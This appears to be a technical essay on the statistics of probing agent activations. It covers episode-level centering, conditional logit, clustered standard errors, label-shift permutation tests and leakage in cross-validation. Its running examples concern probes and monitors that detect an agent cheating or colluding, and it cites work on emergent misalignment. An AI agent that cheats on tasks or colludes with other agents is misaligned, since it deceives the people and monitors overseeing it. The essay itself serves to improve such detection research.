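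Each framing appears in six of the 36 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. An unusual evaluation framing affects all six of its pairs, and averaging over the deployment framings does not cancel its effect. Treating the pairs as independent gave an estimated reliability of 0.629 for the full design, compared with 0.257 from the crossed analysis.

These figures come from only four models, and when Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, the reliability of a single pair ranged up to 0.263. The variance estimates can also change substantially with the sample. In a mixed model of seven models from three families, the estimated variance between families was zero, and the reliability of comparing families with one pair of framings was 0.00002. Adding a fourth family raised that reliability to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because all the models in the new family are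 small, so the fit could not separate the effects of family and size. Variance estimates based on only three or four families, or three or four system prompts, are therefore unreliable.

### From thousands of coordinates to one score

All of these models describe a single number per step. With 4,096 coordinates, a full random-slope model would have a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from a few hundred episodes. Fitting a separate random intercept to each coordinate is feasible, but each coordinate then has its own variances and therefore its own fraction to subtract. The confound therefore remains at different strengths in different coordinates and can tilt the direction.

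A better approach is to split the episodes in two. The researcher centers the activations in one part to find the direction, then projects the uncentered activations of the other part onto it. This gives one score per step. A mixed model of the scores can include each episode's mean label, random slopes and effects for prompts. The split should keep all episodes of a task on the same side, as in any held-out test.

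Using the same steps for both stages would make the slope meaningless. Suppose the concept has no effect, and each of 4,096 coordinates contains independent noise with variance 1. The difference in means between 500 positive and 500 negative steps has a length of about √(4,096 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 4.0. Along this direction, the two groups in the training data are four standard deviations apart by chance, but the expected gap on new episodes is zero.

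The mixed model's standard errors treat the direction as fixed. They reflect uncertainty about how well this direction works on new runs, but not how much the direction would change if the researcher collected the first set of episodes again. A cluster bootstrap that repeats both stages accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

### An intercept for every episode in a logistic probe

So far the label has been the predictor. A logistic probe reverses the roles and models the probability that a step is positive as

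1 / (1 + exp(−(α_i + w·h_it)))

with a separate intercept α_i for each episode. In a linear regression, errors in the estimated intercepts do not bias the slope. In a logistic regression they do. More episodes do not help, because each new episode brings a new intercept that the software must estimate from only T steps. The statisticians Neyman and Scott described this incidental parameters problem in 1948.

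For two-step episodes, the bias doubles the probe's slope. An episode whose two labels are the same gives no information about w, since an infinite positive or negative intercept fits it perfectly. When one step is positive and the other negative, the best-fitting intercept makes the two predicted probabilities add up to 1. The predicted log-odds that the first step is the positive one are then half of w·(h_i1 − h_i2). But given that exactly one step is positive, the true log-odds are all of w·(h_i1 − h_i2), so the estimated w has to be twice the true w to match them.

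For longer episodes and weak effects, the estimate is too large by a factor of T/(T − 1), which is an excess of about 11 percent at ten steps and 2 percent at fifty. This factor is the same for every coordinate, so the ranking of steps does not change, but the predicted probabilities are too extreme. With thousands of coordinates and no penalty on the weights, overfitting will usually be a much bigger problem than this bias.

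Centering the activations and fitting one common intercept does not solve the problem, because it fits a different model. A step whose activation is average for its run should get a probability near 0.8 if the agent cheats in 80 percent of that run's steps, and near 0.2 if it cheats in 20 percent. After centering, both steps have an activation of zero, so the probe gives them the same probability. Ignoring the difference in base rates also flattens the slope. In the coding and booking example, a weak signal keeps only 0.16/0.25 = 64 percent of its true slope, the same factor by which half-finished centering shortened the difference in means.

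A linear probe fitted by least squares avoids the incidental parameters problem, but runs with a single label pull its slope toward zero because their activations vary while their labels do not. With a single score as the predictor, if half of its within-episode variation comes from these runs, the estimated slope is half of what the runs with both labels would give alone.

### Conditional logit

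Conditional logit removes the intercepts instead of estimating them. It takes the number of positive steps in an episode as given and models only which steps they are. For an episode with one positive step, the probability that it is step s is

exp(w·h_is) / Σ exp(w·h_it)

where the sum runs over all steps of the episode. Including α_i would multiply the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(α_i), so it cancels. Anything else that adds the same amount to every step's log-odds cancels too, including the part of the activation that is constant during the run. For two-step episodes, the formula uses the whole difference w·(h_i1 − h_i2), which is why the doubling disappears.

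The data of Zheng and colleagues fit this form exactly, because each of their transcripts has one step that caused the failure. Their pooled logistic probe estimates separately for each step whether it is the one that caused the failure. Conditional logit would compare the steps within a transcript to find the most likely cause, which is what someone investigating a failed run wants to know.

When an episode has several positive steps, the denominator sums over every way of choosing that many steps from the episode. For 10 positive steps out of 50, there are about 10 billion ways, but a recursion that adds one step at a time computes the sum in about 500 operations. The researcher can therefore train the probe by gradient descent with the usual penalty on its weights.

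The method drops episodes whose steps all have the same label, as averaging within-episode differences does. It also assumes that earlier labels do not affect later activations, so such feedback can bias it. Because it never estimates α_i, it can rank the steps within an episode but cannot give the probability that a given step is positive.

A researcher who needs probabilities can use Mundlak's approach and fit a logistic mixed model to the one-dimensional score, with the episode's mean score as an extra predictor. Wooldridge's extension covers such nonlinear models when episodes differ in length. The slope no longer exactly matches the one from conditional logit, because the mixed model relies on an assumption about how the intercepts depend on the mean score. If that assumption is wrong, the slope can be biased.

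## Standard errors and tests after centering

Centering subtracts each episode's mean, which removes the bias from anything that stays constant during a run. Clustering by episode changes the estimate's standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) but not the estimate itself, so that the steps of one run no longer count as independent evidence.

Centering and clustering standard errors by episode can't replace each other. In the coding and booking example, the pooled difference in means gives the code coordinate a weight of 0.6, but the correct weight is zero. All runs of one kind are identical in the example, so the standard error clustered by episode is exactly zero and the wrong weight looks certain. Centering corrects the weight, but in real runs the remaining noise can still be correlated from one step to the next, which makes ordinary standard errors wrong.

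### What a thousand steps are worth

Suppose that each episode has m steps and that the errors within an episode have an intraclass correlation of r. The variance of an average over all steps is then larger than it would be for independent steps by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

With 25 steps per episode and r = 0.2, the factor is 5.8, so 1,000 steps from 40 episodes are equivalent to about 172 independent steps. The same factor applies to the difference between positive and negative steps if the label is constant within each episode, as with a persona.

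If the label changes within episodes, the design effect for the pooled difference in means also depends on the label's intraclass correlation, r_c, and becomes 1 + (m − 1) · r_c · r.

| Label | r_c | Design effect | 1,000 steps are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each episode | 1 | 5.8 | 172 |
| Clustered as in the coding and booking example | 0.29 | 2.4 | about 420 |
| Same share of positives in every episode | −0.04 | 0.8 | 1,250 |

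In the last row, the correlation makes the estimate more precise. Every episode has the same proportion of positive and negative steps, so the shift common to an episode's steps cancels out of the difference, leaving only the noise of individual steps. Centering also cancels this shift when the proportions differ between episodes.

The first row describes most evaluations of language models, which average scores over questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors whenever questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, so the average was about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for math problems translated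 into several languages and 1.10 for a second reading test.

### What centering leaves in the errors

The table assumes that a constant shift is the only source of correlation within an episode. If that were true, the only remaining problem after centering would be counting the degrees of freedom. Estimating each episode's mean uses up one, so N episodes of T steps leave N(T − 1) instead of NT. Software that fits episode intercepts makes this correction automatically. A researcher who centers the data before running an ordinary regression has to multiply the standard error by √(T/(T − 1)), which raises it by 12 percent for five-step episodes and by 1 percent for fifty-step ones.

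Centering also makes independent noise correlated across steps. In an episode of T steps, subtracting the mean gives every pair of centered noise values a correlation of −1/(T − 1), because the centered values must sum to zero. This does not affect the regression slope, since the centered labels also sum to zero and the subtracted mean drops out. But it can mislead someone who checks the centered residuals for dependence between neighboring steps, because in five-step episodes independent noise would produce a correlation of −0.25.

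Real dependence between neighboring steps is more serious, and centering does not remove it. For example, episodes might each have twenty steps, with the concept present in the last five, and noise with a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring steps, 0.25 between steps two apart, and so on. The true standard error of the slope is then 1.54 times the ordinary one, even after the correction for degrees of freedom, and a test at the 5 percent level would reject a true null hypothesis about 20 percent of the time. If the five positive steps were scattered at random through each episode, the ordinary formula would be right on average. The error arises when noise persists across steps and labels also come in stretches, and agent runs probably have both.

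Centering also doesn't remove variation in the concept's effect from run to run, which a random slope would model. If the effect has a variance of 1 across runs, the step-level noise has a variance of 4, and the agent cheats in 25 of the 50 steps in each run, the ordinary standard error is about half what it should be.

A clustered standard error covers both problems. Write c̃_it for the centered label and e_it for the residual of the centered regression. The squared standard error of the slope is

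Σ_i (Σ_t c̃_it e_it)² / (Σ_i Σ_t c̃_it²)²

The inner sum in the numerator runs over the steps of one episode, and the squaring comes afterward. Errors that reinforce one another within an episode therefore increase the result, whatever their pattern. For a 0/1 label, the inner sum equals w_i(d_i − β), where d_i is the difference in means within episode i, β is the slope, and w_i = T_i p_i(1 − p_i) is the weight of that episode in the regression. The formula then simplifies to

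Σ_i w_i²(d_i − β)² / (Σ_i w_i)²

The clustered standard error depends only on how much the within-episode differences d_i vary across episodes. With equal weights, it is almost exactly the standard deviation of the d_i divided by the square root of their number. An episode with only one label has zero weight, so a collection of 300 episodes in which 12 contain both labels has only 12 clusters.

### Two thousand genes or eleven

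Biologists have documented the problem of testing adjusted data without accounting for the adjustment. Laboratories measure gene activity in batches, and each batch shifts the readings, much as an episode shifts activations. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) discusses an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, using 34 samples of one and 11 of the other. The samples were spread across 17 chips, several of which held only one of the two treatments. The original researchers removed the chip effects with a program called ComBat, set to preserve the differences between treatments, and then tested the adjusted data without accounting for the chips.

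Following that procedure, Nygaard and colleagues found 2,011 genes with different activity at a false discovery rate of 5 percent. When they left the data alone and put the chip into the statistical model instead, they found 11. (The original analysis had also counted two readings of the same sample as separate observations, which is like counting two tokens of one step.)

They then replaced the measurements with random numbers, kept the design, and ran the procedure again. The test statistics were still too large, by a factor that depended on how unevenly the treatments were spread across the batches, and collecting more samples did not correct this.

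For two groups, the factor follows from their formula for the effective sample size. The effective size is the sum of the weights w_i, and the nominal size is what that sum would be if every episode had the same share of positives. The ratio of effective to nominal size is the within-episode share of the label's variance, which is 0.64 in the coding and booking example. A researcher could repeat the biologists' mistake by estimating the episode intercepts together with the slope, subtracting those intercepts from the activations, and running an ordinary t-test on the result. The standard error would then be √0.64 = 0.8 times the correct one. With independent noise and no true effect, the test would reject about 12 percent of the time instead of 5.

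Plain centering, which subtracts the whole mean and so shrinks the difference between the groups, errs in the other direction. The same t-test would give a statistic 20 percent too small and reject a true null only about 1.4 percent of the time. This avoids excess false positives but wastes data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction*, likewise find that two-step correction can exaggerate or diminish significance. They trace the problem to the correlation that arises when every adjusted value depends on all the others in its batch, and they account for that correlation in the second analysis. With agent activations, it is easier to fit the intercepts and the slope to the original values in one regression.

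The check with random numbers also works here. We replace the activations with noise, keep the episodes and labels, and run the entire analysis many times. If the test is valid, about 5 percent of the p-values should fall below 0.05. The noise should be correlated from step to step, as the real activations are, because independent noise would not reveal the error from serial correlation.

### Clustering by episode or by task

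When an agent attempts each task several times, the episodes of one task may also resemble one another, which raises the question of whether to cluster standard errors by task. Researchers often settle such questions by habit. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, ask why economists cluster by state but not by gender. In the 2017 version of the paper, they argue that clustering is appropriate if the researcher sampled whole clusters from a larger population or if the treatment was assigned by cluster. If neither is true, they say the researcher should not cluster, even if doing so would change the standard errors.

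For agents, the right level for clustering standard errors usually depends on how the data were sampled. A researcher who runs each of 20 tasks ten times and wants to generalize to other tasks should cluster by task, because the tasks are a sample. If the claim concerns only further runs of those 20 tasks, clustering by episode is enough. When the researcher randomly assigns a persona to each run, the assignment is also at the episode level. But if there are only three persona prompts, a claim about personas in general rests on three clusters.

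Clustering by task can give a much larger standard error than clustering by episode. Suppose 200 episodes are split evenly across 20 tasks, and the within-episode differences d_i have a total variance of 1, with 0.2 between tasks. Clustering by episode gives a standard error of √(1/200) = 0.071, while clustering by task gives √(0.2/20 + 0.8/200) = 0.118. Unlimited further runs of the same tasks would reduce the latter only to 0.10, so the researcher needs new tasks to lower it further.

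According to the 2017 version, however, clustering is unnecessary if the regression includes an intercept for every cluster and the effect is the same everywhere. A uniform effect is a strong assumption for a concept direction, and labels that come in stretches are a further reason to cluster. The standard clustered formula can also give standard errors that are too large when the data include a substantial fraction of all the clusters that exist.

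Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, clustered by task in an experiment on customer-service agents. Some agents received a written plan for the task, and others received the same number of shuffled words. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points. The pairs came from only 23 tasks, so they resampled whole tasks and obtained a 90 percent interval of 1.15 to 13.36 points. If the estimate is roughly normal, a 95 percent interval would just include zero. For two of the four models, leaving out that model alone also made the 90 percent interval include zero. Resampling tasks does not account for this dependence on the choice of models.

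### Few clusters

The clustered formula is accurate only with many clusters. It estimates the variance from the spread of the d_i around their average, and that spread is a little too small because the average is computed from the same values. Using a normal distribution also leaves out the uncertainty in the variance estimate. With equal weights and normally distributed d_i, a nominal 95 percent interval from the formula above contains the true value about 90 percent of the time with ten episodes and 85 percent with five.

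Unequal weights make this worse. Suppose there are ten fifty-step episodes, one with twenty positive steps and nine with one each. The first episode has a weight of 12, and the others have 0.98 each. The effective number of clusters is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 2.8 here.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested confidence intervals on real benchmark results. One benchmark consists of math problems made by varying a small number of templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

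A common alternative to the formula is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole clusters with replacement, recomputes the estimate each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Its intervals contained the true score 97 percent of the time with 50 templates, 93 percent with 20, and 85 percent with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software tasks, this rate fell from 91 percent with eight code repositories to 53 percent with two. It was zero with one repository, because every resample was identical.

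Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by widening it by the square root of the design effect, using an intraclass correlation taken from other data. This restored coverage to between 93 and 98 percent for the standard score on the concentrated samples. But coverage was as low as 76 percent for the chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts, where the correlation was hard to estimate. A researcher with five mixed episodes could similarly take the variation in d_i from an earlier, larger collection if the model and concept are the same.

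Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticize Miller's approach more broadly in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies normal intervals in large samples.) They simulated benchmarks with grouped questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals had the right coverage in small samples, and the bootstrap did poorly too. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did well at every sample size. Part of its advantage comes from the test, because the simulation drew the true values from the model's prior, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. With mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones.

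The criticism concerns success rates, which lie between 0 and 1 and are often close to one of those limits. If a model gets every question right, the normal-approximation confidence interval has zero width. Within-episode AUROCs near 1 have the same problem. A slope is unbounded, so the main concern for slopes is the small number of clusters.

The wild cluster bootstrap is designed for that case. The researcher assumes that the concept has no effect, computes the residuals under this assumption, and randomly picks +1 or −1 for each episode to multiply all its residuals by. Using the same sign for the whole episode preserves the correlation within it. The researcher then recomputes the slope divided by its clustered standard error, repeats this thousands of times, and checks how often the result is at least as extreme as the one from the original data. As Qiu notes, this works better than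 the plain formula but still relies on the clusters in the sample. Five episodes allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and with six episodes it is about 0.03.

### Shuffling labels within episodes

A permutation test checks whether the labels have any relation to the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels among the steps within each episode, recomputes the statistic, and compares the real value with the values from shuffled labels. Each episode keeps its activations and its number of positive steps, so an episode-level confound cannot make the result significant. Shuffling across all episodes would break the link between the confound and the label, and a pooled probe could then score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones just by detecting the task.

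The p-value from B shuffles is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of shuffled values at least as extreme as the real one, so it can never be zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. This minimum depends only on the number of shuffles and is not an estimate of the true p-value.

Shuffling single steps assumes that any order of the labels was equally likely. In the example with persistent noise and five positive steps at the end, shuffling scatters the positive labels through the run, so the noise largely averages out. The shuffled slopes therefore vary too little, and the test rejects a true null about 20 percent of the time, as often as with the ordinary formula.

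Shifting the labels keeps their order. The researcher moves the whole sequence of labels in each episode forward by a random number of steps, wrapping any that pass the end around to the beginning. The five positive steps then usually stay together, which lowers the false positive rate in the example from 20 to about 6.5 percent. The rate remains slightly too high because some shifts split the five steps between the end and the start of the episode.

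Shifting the labels still changes their position in the episode. If activations drift during an episode and the agent tends to cheat late, the real labels will match the drift better than the shifted ones, and the test will be significant even if the activations have nothing to do with cheating. For episodes of equal length, the researcher can instead exchange complete label sequences between episodes, pairing the labels of one with the centered activations of another. This preserves both the order of the labels and their position. If the concept begins at the same step in every episode, all exchanges give the same result and the p-value is 1, as it should be, because such data cannot separate the concept from position.

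### The uncertainty of a whole direction

So far the estimate has been a single number, such as one coordinate. A direction has thousands of coordinates, and separate standard errors for each would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole direction. A researcher can more usefully resample episodes, or tasks if they are the clusters, and repeat the entire procedure on each resample, including the centering, the choice of layer and the final extraction. Each repetition yields a new value of whatever the paper will report, such as the cosine between the directions for two concepts, which the researcher records.

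The cosine between a resampled direction and the original estimate overstates the estimate's accuracy, because resampling adds noise to an estimate that is already noisy. Suppose the sampling error of an extracted direction is as long as the true direction v. In thousands of dimensions the two are nearly perpendicular, so the estimate has a cosine of about 1/√2 = 0.71 with v. A resampled direction has a cosine of about √(2/3) = 0.82 with the estimate.

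Splitting the episodes into halves gives a better estimate. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine of q with each other, the direction from all the data has a cosine of about √(2q/(1 + q)) with v. In this example q is 0.33, which gives the correct 0.71. The calculation measures only sampling error, because a confound in both halves will also make their directions agree.

If a researcher tests several layers and reports the best one, a p-value that ignores this selection is invalid. In the thirty runs from the earlier power calculation, the within-episode AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.040. If 40 layers contain no signal and their scores are independent, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.59 on average, and the chance that at least one passes a 5 percent test is 87 percent. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real figures are lower,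 but the selection still inflates them.

Fitting the direction is also a choice, and it allows much more freedom. Formulas that assume a fixed score don't apply to the steps used to fit the direction. One solution is to choose the direction and layer on some episodes and test them on others. Another is to include every choice in the permutation test, which means refitting the direction at all layers for each shift of the labels, keeping the best score each time, and comparing the real best score with these. This test uses all the data, and its p-value is valid if the shifts are valid. A significant result shows that some layer has within-episode information about the label, but not how well the direction would work on new runs.

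If the directions were fixed in advance, correcting the p-values is enough. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k, the next smallest by k − 1, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the previous one to match it. Nadaf (2026) uses this method in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* and counts together the tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". This group includes all the layers a researcher tried but excludes a single hypothesis fixed before the experiment.

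### The unit and the population

Nadaf is also unusually explicit about what counts as one observation. The paper is about why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. One set of tests has 195 prompt identifiers, but many label paraphrases of the same question, and merging those leaves 75 clusters. In another set, 5,200 generated answers come from only eight prompts. If answers to the same prompt were perfectly alike, treating all 5,200 as independent would make a confidence interval about 25 times too narrow.

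One conclusion in the paper did depend on the unit of analysis. Nadaf wanted to show that an effect was negligible, meaning smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and the interval from the 195 rows, −0.334 to 0.139, lay inside that range. If paraphrases were perfectly alike, using the 75 clusters as the unit would widen the interval by a factor of √(195/75) = 1.6, to about −0.48 to 0.28, which extends past the −0.4 limit. Nadaf therefore makes only the weaker claim that the test found no effect.

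Nadaf also points out that resampling prompts holds the trained models fixed, so the interval covers variation from the choice of prompts but not from training the model again. For comparisons between separately trained models, Nadaf therefore estimates the variance between training runs and adds it to the variance from the prompts. The same limitation applies to a concept direction from one agent, since resampling that agent's episodes doesn't account for how the direction might change in the next version of the model.

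In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked language models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. For each model and condition, they created 30 simulated participants, each an independent series of calls to the same model with its own random order of questions. They bootstrapped their intervals by resampling whole participants and refitting the rating model each time. They state that the intervals reflect variation in the questions, their order and the model's random sampling for one configuration, not variation among humans, models or model versions.

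In their results for Gemini 3 Flash, the gain in rated feeling from winning exceeded the loss from losing by 24.3 points on their scale, with a 95 percent interval of 23.6 to 24.9. Across the nine models in the main comparison, this difference ranged from −1.3 to 24.3. The narrow interval is correct for Gemini 3 Flash but would be badly wrong for language models in general.

They also acknowledge a second limitation. They predicted the models' choices from each participant's fitted ratings but did not refit the ratings in every resample, so the resulting intervals omit the uncertainty in those ratings. A mixed model of probe scores similarly omits the uncertainty in the probe's direction.

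A paper on a centered direction should therefore report:

- the number of tasks, episodes and steps, and how many episodes contain both labels
- the unit whose mean the researcher subtracted, and how much weight each episode received
- the level of clustering, and the tasks, runs or models to which the interval applies
- the method behind the interval or p-value, and which parts of the analysis each resample or permutation repeated
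- every layer, token position and extraction method the researcher tried, and which episodes decided among them
- for a result near zero, the smallest effect that the data could have detected

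## Scoring a centered probe on held-out runs

Researchers usually use cross-validation to measure how well a probe fitted to centered activations works on runs that were not used to fit it. They divide the data into parts called folds, fit the probe on all but one fold, score it on the remaining fold, and repeat this for every fold. With agent data, assigning individual steps to folds at random can make the score much too high or much too low.

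### The procedure

1. Assign whole episodes to folds. If the probe has to work on new tasks, keep all episodes of a task in the same fold.
2. Subtract from each episode the mean of its own activations, in training and test folds alike, without using the labels.
3. Fit everything that combines information from several episodes on the training folds only. This includes the scale of each coordinate, the average effect of each step number, any principal components and the probe itself.
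4. Choose the layer and the penalty on the weights by a second cross-validation inside the training folds, again with whole episodes or tasks.
5. Report the pooled AUROC and the within-episode AUROC of the test folds side by side.

If all of an episode's steps are in one fold, subtracting the episode's mean before the split gives the same numbers as subtracting it afterward, because the mean depends only on those steps. This isn't true of task means when episodes of the same task are in different folds.

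Each fold has its own probe, and different probes' scores may have different scales. Computing the pooled AUROC in each fold and averaging the results is therefore safer than mixing scores from all folds. The within-episode AUROC avoids this problem because one probe scores all the steps of an episode.

### How the two scores diverge

In the earlier example of coding and booking runs, each run has ten steps, and the agent cheats in eight steps of every coding run and two steps of every booking run. Suppose a detector's score rises by 1 when the agent cheats and has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the score is also 1 higher at every step of a booking run, for a reason unrelated to cheating.

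| Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-episode AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate for code | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Coordinate for code, centered | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheating detector | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Cheating detector, centered | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Cheating detector minus the mean of the run's honest steps | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The coordinate for code is unrelated to cheating but has the same pooled AUROC as the centered detector, so only the within-episode AUROC distinguishes them.

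Centering the test runs doesn't change the within-episode AUROC, because it moves all scores in a run by the same amount. A researcher who wants only this number can skip centering. Centering does change the pooled AUROC. It helps by removing the unrelated difference between coding and booking runs, but it also lowers every score in a coding run by 0.8 and every score in a booking run by only 0.2. This shrinks the average gap between a cheating step in a coding run and an honest step in a booking run from 1 to 0.4, and 64 percent of all pairs of a cheating and an honest step are of this kind.

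In the last row, subtracting the mean of the honest steps restores the lost level and raises the pooled AUROC to 0.91. Centering must not use the honesty labels, though, because a monitor doesn't have them.

The within-episode AUROC is the right measure for finding the bad step in a given run. The pooled AUROC matters for a monitor that applies one threshold to all runs. For a centered score, however, the pooled AUROC also depends on how unevenly the concept is spread across runs, so it isn't comparable between datasets.

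Changing the split and the score at the same time makes a result hard to interpret. With random folds, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B meant to detect agents instructed to collude had a pooled AUROC between 0.61 and 0.66 at the nine layers tested. With whole scenarios held out, its average AUROC within scenarios was between 0.55 and 0.63. The drop could come from the probe having learned the scenarios or from the switch to comparisons within a scenario.

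The drop could even be due to chance. Each scenario had two honest and two colluding prompts, so its AUROC could take only five values, and even an uninformative score would vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.32. The observed standard deviations were 0.33 to 0.37. With 50 scenarios (200 prompts), the standard error is about 0.05, roughly the size of the drop. Computing the within-scenario AUROC under both splits would at least have distinguished between the first two explanations.

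### Near-copies on both sides of a split

The steps of one run share most of their context, so a step in the test fold often has a near-copy in the training folds. A probe that memorizes the copy gets the test step right if the two have the same label, as neighboring steps usually do, and wrong if they have opposite labels.

Yen (2026) encountered the second case in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. The probe was meant to detect when a passage contradicts what Qwen2.5-7B learned in training. Each example came in two versions, one with the original answer and one with a substitute. When Yen split the rows at random, many pairs were divided between the training and test sets, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy was 0.56 when the two versions were kept together.

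The bad split also made held-out accuracy useless for choosing a layer, and the better split did not fix this. Yen wanted to use the probe on a different kind of text, claims that the model had extracted from biographies with an altered year. Layer 20 had a higher accuracy than layer 28 on properly split training data (0.88 against 0.82), but on the biographies its AUROC was only 0.63, compared with 0.98 for layer 28. Held-out accuracy helps in choosing a layer only to the extent that the held-out data resembles the text the probe will score. Random directions could also score high on the biographies. At layer 28, the middle 95 percent of them had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91, so a held-out score on a small, structured test set needs a comparison with random directions.

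A probe can score perfectly on a meaningless distinction when near-copies with the same label appear in both training and test data. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered instructions in a list. With rows split at random, the AUROC was 1.00 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B. The 120 rows contained only 60 distinct texts, but keeping identical texts on the same side of the split lowered the scores only to 0.99 and 0.89, because the same instruction still appeared on both sides with different text around it. Holding out whole instructions lowered them to 0.56 and 0.60. For agents, removing duplicate steps is therefore not enough without also keeping each run on one side of the split.

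A probe for a second distinction in the same data, between two levels of claimed authority, kept an AUROC of at least 0.96 under every split, so it had not just memorized the instructions. Its score may still have had little to do with authority, since it did almost as well when Leong replaced the authority wording with nonsense tokens.

A result can still be correct when data has leaked between folds. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models on random data, then trained a probe to tell the versions apart. Some identical or nearly identical activations were in different folds. After Zolfaghari grouped them, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on, so the two versions were easy to distinguish. Another probe separated models trained on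 correct answers from models trained on incorrect ones, and grouping by question lowered its AUROC by at most 0.0192.

A random split can also distort a probe's score only slightly when neighboring positions are very similar. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models long strings of letters from 40 random processes, each with a hidden state that changes over time. Linear probes on the activations predicted the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. These probabilities change slowly, so a random split places test positions between very similar training positions.

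With the random split, the probes explained a median of 98.6 percent of the variance. Training on one continuous block and testing on the rest gave 97.0 percent, and testing on a different string gave 97.6 percent. The larger drops came mainly from one family of processes. For its slowest process, the figure for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 88 percent to 64 percent on the continuous split and 74 percent on a new string. Balcells and colleagues suggest that a short block of a slow process may not include enough of the possible states to train the probe well. If so, part of the drop comes from less varied training data rather than from removing a leak. Agent runs can have the same problem if the training folds contain only a few long episodes.

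### Centering before splitting up an episode

If the steps of an episode are split across folds, centering the whole episode first leaks information between them, even when no two steps are alike. The centered steps add up to zero, so each held-out step equals the negative of the sum of the other centered steps in its episode.

Suppose the activations in the hundred coding and hundred booking runs are independent noise in 4,096 coordinates. Every probe should then have an AUROC of 0.5. A researcher centers each run, holds out one step at a time, and scores that step along the difference in means of all the other steps. This procedure produces a pooled AUROC of about 0.29 and a within-episode AUROC of about 0.60, both of which are artifacts.

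In a coding run, most of the other steps are cheating steps, so a held-out step's activation points away from theirs and gets a low score. In a booking run, most of the other steps are honest, so a held-out step gets a high score. Since most cheating steps are in coding runs, the pooled ranking is backward. Within a single coding run, the ranking reverses. For a held-out cheating step, the other steps are seven cheating and two honest, while for a held-out honest step they are eight cheating and one honest. The honest step therefore scores even lower, which looks like a weak signal.

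For episodes of T steps, this leak puts the average positive step below the average negative one whenever the between-episode share of the label's variance exceeds 1/T. In the example, the share is 0.36, well above the threshold of 0.10. If every episode has the same number of positives, the share is zero and the leak inflates the pooled score instead. Yen's pairs would have been an extreme case of this inflation because, after centering, the two versions of an example are exact opposites with opposite labels, so a probe that memorized one would get the other right.

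A related problem occurs in brain imaging. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted people's gender from brain scans while trying to remove the influence of brain size. A common method is to regress every scan feature on brain size, using all participants, and then run the cross-validation on the residuals. This pushed performance significantly below chance in every analysis of one kind of scan data and in some analyses of the other.

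The effect also appeared in random data, and it grew with the number of features and with the correlation between the confound and the label. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, the classifier's accuracy was 0 percent. Regressing out a confound that is perfectly correlated with the label leaves every feature with exactly zero correlation with the label over the whole dataset. If a feature happens to be higher for one class in the training part, it must be lower for that class in the test part, so the classifier gets the test part wrong.

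The bias can make a real signal look like a confound. In one study, removing the effect of reaction time left researchers unable to decode which rule a person was following, and Snoek and colleagues suggest the bias as a possible explanation. A later study controlled for reaction time differently, and its researchers could still decode the rules.

Their solution is to estimate the effect of brain size using only the training participants, then apply that estimate to correct both the training and held-out participants. With this correction, performance stayed at chance on random data. On the brain scans, it was about 0.70, compared with about 0.85 without any correction. The 2019 journal version concludes that, of the methods tested, only this one appears to control for confounds properly.

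The researcher can't estimate a new episode's mean from the training folds, so it has to be computed from the test episode itself. This is safe as long as the whole episode is in the test fold. The effect of step number applies to all episodes, so the researcher can estimate it from the training folds, as Snoek and colleagues do for the effect of brain size.

They also found a bias in the other direction when they balanced the data by discarding participants until brain size no longer differed between the classes. In a simulated example chosen because the effect was large, accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The discarded cases were mostly difficult ones. The classifier got 75 percent of them wrong, compared with 20 percent of the rest. A researcher who discards agent steps to balance tools or context lengths could introduce the same bias, and could detect it by comparing the probe's error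 rates on the discarded and remaining steps.

### Thresholds before the run is over

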